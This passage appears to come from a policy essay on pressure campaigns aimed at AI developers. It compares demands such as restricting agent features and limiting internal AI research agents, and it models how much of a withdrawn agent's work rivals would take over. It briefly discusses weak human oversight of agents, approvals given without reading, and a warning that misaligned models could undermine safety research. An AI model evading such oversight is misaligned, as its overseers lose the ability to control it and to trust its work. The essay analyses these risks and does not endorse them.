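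Ordinary shareholders have almost no control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's seven founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. Employees get a class of stock that carries votes only on limited matters. Only one of the five classes of common stock is for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't use the binding vote in Broccardo and colleagues' model. Alphabet's founders have shares with ten votes each. OpenAI is still private, although Brockman says it could be ready to list in 2027.

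Selling Anthropic's shares would probably also do little. *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) reports that the company listed in November at $83 a share, above its earlier range of $70 to $78. Investors were therefore not avoiding it. Anthropic also held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it does not need to raise more money soon.

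Founders' control can help campaigners, because they need to persuade seven people instead of thousands, and those seven can accept a lower profit without fear of being outvoted.

### Officials after the 2026 elections

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has made it riskier for developers to refuse military uses. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company thinks the dispute might do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers could delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

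Other officials are pushing in the opposite direction. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, demanded information from Anthropic on subjects including privacy and product safety. In November Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Representative Greg Casar has called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and Reason magazine reports that he considers the ban a priority for the new Congress. President Trump would still have to sign any such law, unless Congress overrode his veto.

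If Egorov and Harstad are right that companies regulate themselves to prevent legislation, developers will probably offer more voluntary limits in 2027. Campaigners may then get concessions more easily, but companies would choose those concessions partly to make legislation seem unnecessary.

### Four demands compared

The conditions give different answers depending on what campaigners want a developer to do.

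| Demand | Main cost to the developer | Substitute | Can outsiders check? | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End autonomy as a research aim | Most of its expected growth | None of similar value | Hardly | The 2023 pause letter |
| Restrict risky features | Convenience, and some sales | Agents that ask first | Yes, by using the product | *Gender Shades* |
| Refuse particular uses | One contract or type of customer | Other customers | Partly | Project Maven |
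| Limit agents that do AI research inside the company | A slower route to the next model | Human researchers, at a slower pace | Hardly | KAIST's assurance about weapons |

The demand that companies give up autonomy as a research aim fits the conditions worst. According to Franzen, Anthropic wants Claude to work for long periods on open-ended tasks and eventually to run millions of copies at once. That makes Anthropic a specialist with only a poor substitute, so under the rule for conceding, it would be expected to refuse. Google could absorb the loss, but it would leave the market to its competitors. The demand is also vague, because the same improvements in reasoning and planning help a model both answer questions and act on its own.

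A demand to restrict risky features fits the evidence much better. Suppose campaigners ask that no agent log in to a person's email or bank account and act there unattended. The developer could instead offer an agent that does the same work but stops for approval at important steps, and anyone with a subscription could check whether it stops. The demand would also cost Anthropic little revenue from office work for now, since business users who do not write code spend less than $75 a month on average, Rijo reports. That cost could rise if campaigners wait, because Anthropic says more people took up Cowork than had taken up Claude Code at the same stage.

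Coding is different because customers pay for long stretches of unattended work. Johnston and colleagues report that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. An agent that keeps interrupting such a task loses much of its value.

A rule that requires human approval for an agent's actions can also become a symbolic response. More than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week, and people who supervise several agents may approve requests without reading them. Anthropic warns that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with autonomous systems. A technical limit, such as an agent that cannot make payments at all, would be harder to comply with in name only.

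Among the concessions that pressure has won from AI companies, refusing particular uses has the longest record. The protests over Maven, police facial recognition and OpenAI's Pentagon contract all won some restriction on use. Such refusals usually cost a company a small part of its revenue, except when the refused customer is a government willing to retaliate. But a published prohibition depends on enforcement. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers that it later found were breaking its usage policies. On first-half revenue alone, that would be roughly $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion. The company found these customers only after it had supplied them, and outsiders cannot know how many others it missed.

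### Why research inside a company is hardest to see

A developer that limits its internal agents gives up speed, which Anthropic says is essential. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over more and more of its research. The claim may be partly meant to impress investors, but if Anthropic's leaders believe it, they will see a demand to limit internal agents as a threat to the whole business.

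Customers don't use a company's internal agents, so they can't post screenshots of what the agents do. Contracts and sales figures don't show how many are running. Even OpenAI took several days to notice the attack on Hugging Face.

The published figures measure how much staff use AI, not how much the AI does without supervision. According to Amplifying, Anthropic says Claude wrote over 90% of its internal code contributions in September, and that engineers produced more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Johnston and colleagues found that by June the median researcher at OpenAI was generating more than 50 times as much AI output as in November 2025. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that every metric in that study comes from OpenAI itself. None of these numbers shows who chose the experiments or whether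 anyone understood the results. How much AI a laboratory uses doesn't determine how many of the important decisions people make.

The company itself may not know how fast its research is accelerating. In an amended filing in early November, Anthropic told investors that it had in the past noticed large increases in the speed of its own research only after they had happened, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). It added that it might soon reach the level of AI-driven progress at which its safety policy calls for extra precautions, although none of its existing models had reached that level. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models also increasingly do its safety research, and that the company warns misaligned behaviour could undermine that work.

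In the same filing, Anthropic came close to a concession. It said that it does not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely on its own without effective human oversight, and that it is considering a policy change to keep people in control of development. No campaign is known to have asked for this wording. The wording also leaves "effective" undefined, much as KAIST's president did not define meaningful human control.

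People inside the company could check such a promise. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic is willing to have outside evaluators work within the company. Employees can report a broken promise, and Congress can demand documents. Financial filings are less reliable, since Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies often left out a type of risk even after an incident. Reputational pressure can support these checks but can't replace them, because critics can't shame a company for something they don't know about.

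### A worked example of displacement

No developer has yet withdrawn a successful agent under pressure, so the amount of work that would move to rivals has to be assumed. Suppose a developer withdraws an agent that would have done 100 units of work a month for another three years, or 3,600 units in all. Rivals take over either 50% or 95% of the monthly work, starting either one month or one year after the withdrawal.

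| Share replaced | Replacement starts after | Units removed over three years | Share of the total removed | Harm rises if rivals' agents are more harmful per unit by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | One month | 1,850 | 51% | More than 106% |
| 50% | One year | 2,400 | 67% | More than 200% |
| 95% | One month | 275 | 8% | More than 8% |
| 95% | One year | 1,320 | 37% | More than 58% |

For example, if rivals replace 95% after one month, the campaign removes all 100 units in the first month and 5 in each of the other 35, for a total of 275. Rivals do the remaining 3,325. If each unit does 8% more harm when rivals do it, total harm is about the same as without the campaign, and if the difference is larger, the campaign increases total harm.

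Codex's rapid growth in the summer of 2026 suggests that the replacement rate for individual programmers would be closer to 95% after a month. Large businesses that have built Claude Code into their systems might take several months, but most would probably switch to another agent. A replacement rate as low as 50% seems likely only if several developers withdrew together or rivals ran short of computing power.

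The example also assumes that use would have stayed constant, which makes the campaign look more effective. If use instead grew by 5% a month, close to the growth in Claude Code's revenue in the four weeks to August 10, much more of the work would fall in the later months, after rivals had taken over. With 95% replaced after a year, the campaign would remove 21% of the three-year total instead of 37%.

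Restricting one feature is easier on the developer than withdrawing the product, and it should also drive fewer users to other products. Users who are mildly annoyed by a request for approval have less reason to leave than users whose product has disappeared.

### Whether pressure weakens the most careful developer

A serious objection to this kind of campaign is based on the table's figures for harm. The objection is that the companies that care most about criticism give in first, and they may also be the ones that take the most precautions. When they withdraw, their customers move to companies that care less, which leaves the careful developers with less money for safety research and less influence over their competitors and the government. Meanwhile, every developer learns to say less about what its agents do.

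Other industries provide good evidence for the first part of this argument. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft pulled back from police facial recognition while Clearview AI kept growing. Polluting plants polluted just as much under owners who faced less pressure. After Harvard's geoengineering experiment stalled, less open companies were working in the field. In AI, Palantir took over much of what Google gave up in Project Maven. But it is an inference that the same would happen with agents. That inference also depends on which developer is the most careful, and people who have studied the companies disagree about that.

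The evidence that losing sales means losing influence is much weaker, and it comes mainly from developers, who benefit if people believe the claim. Recent events suggest that a careful company can survive at least a modest sacrifice. In October, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own. A month later, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose that morning. But a six-week delay costs far less than giving up an agent that earns $15 billion a year, so it is weak evidence of how the company would survive a large concession.

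The evidence is mixed on whether pressure makes companies more secretive. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the threat of exposure silences some companies, and Carlos and Lewis found companies keeping quiet about environmental awards. Google closed many internal mailing lists after the Maven protest. But in the clearest case involving agents, publicity seems to have had the opposite effect, since OpenAI published six more incidents less than two weeks after Reuters exposed one. The risk of secrecy may be greater for a developer that discloses incidents voluntarily. If critics count published incidents, the company that reports most honestly will look the most dangerous and have a reason to publish fewer.

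Delay may have value even when displacement is almost complete. Pressure can cause delay, as it did with Hoechst's insulin plant, although officials and courts were responsible for much of that delay. For agents, the delay would probably be short. PitchBook's analysts put the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to 12 months, so if a leader stopped, rivals would usually catch up within about a year. Security teams could fix known weaknesses in that time, but nobody has shown that delay from a campaign leads to safer agents.

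Another reply is that norms spread from one company to others. Durand and Vergne found that arms makers sold weapons assets after criticism of their competitors, and OpenAI's amended Pentagon contract included some of the protection Anthropic had sought. But Smith & Wesson's rivals feared its gun safety agreement and did not copy it, and Google later accepted a military contract with weaker wording than OpenAI's. Norms about agents might spread most easily where the rule is visible and easy to adopt, such as a standard list of actions that always need a person's approval. This is a guess based on how companies responded to other demands.

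The third reply is that voluntary concessions make legislation more likely. A year after Monsanto's pledge, the countries in the UN convention recommended against approving sterile seeds, and no such seeds have reached the market. But Microsoft said in 2020 that it would wait for a facial recognition law, and Congress has still not passed one. A voluntary code can also prevent legislation. Anthropic's 14-day wait might become a model for the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require, or legislators who would rather not act could decide that two weeks at one company is enough.
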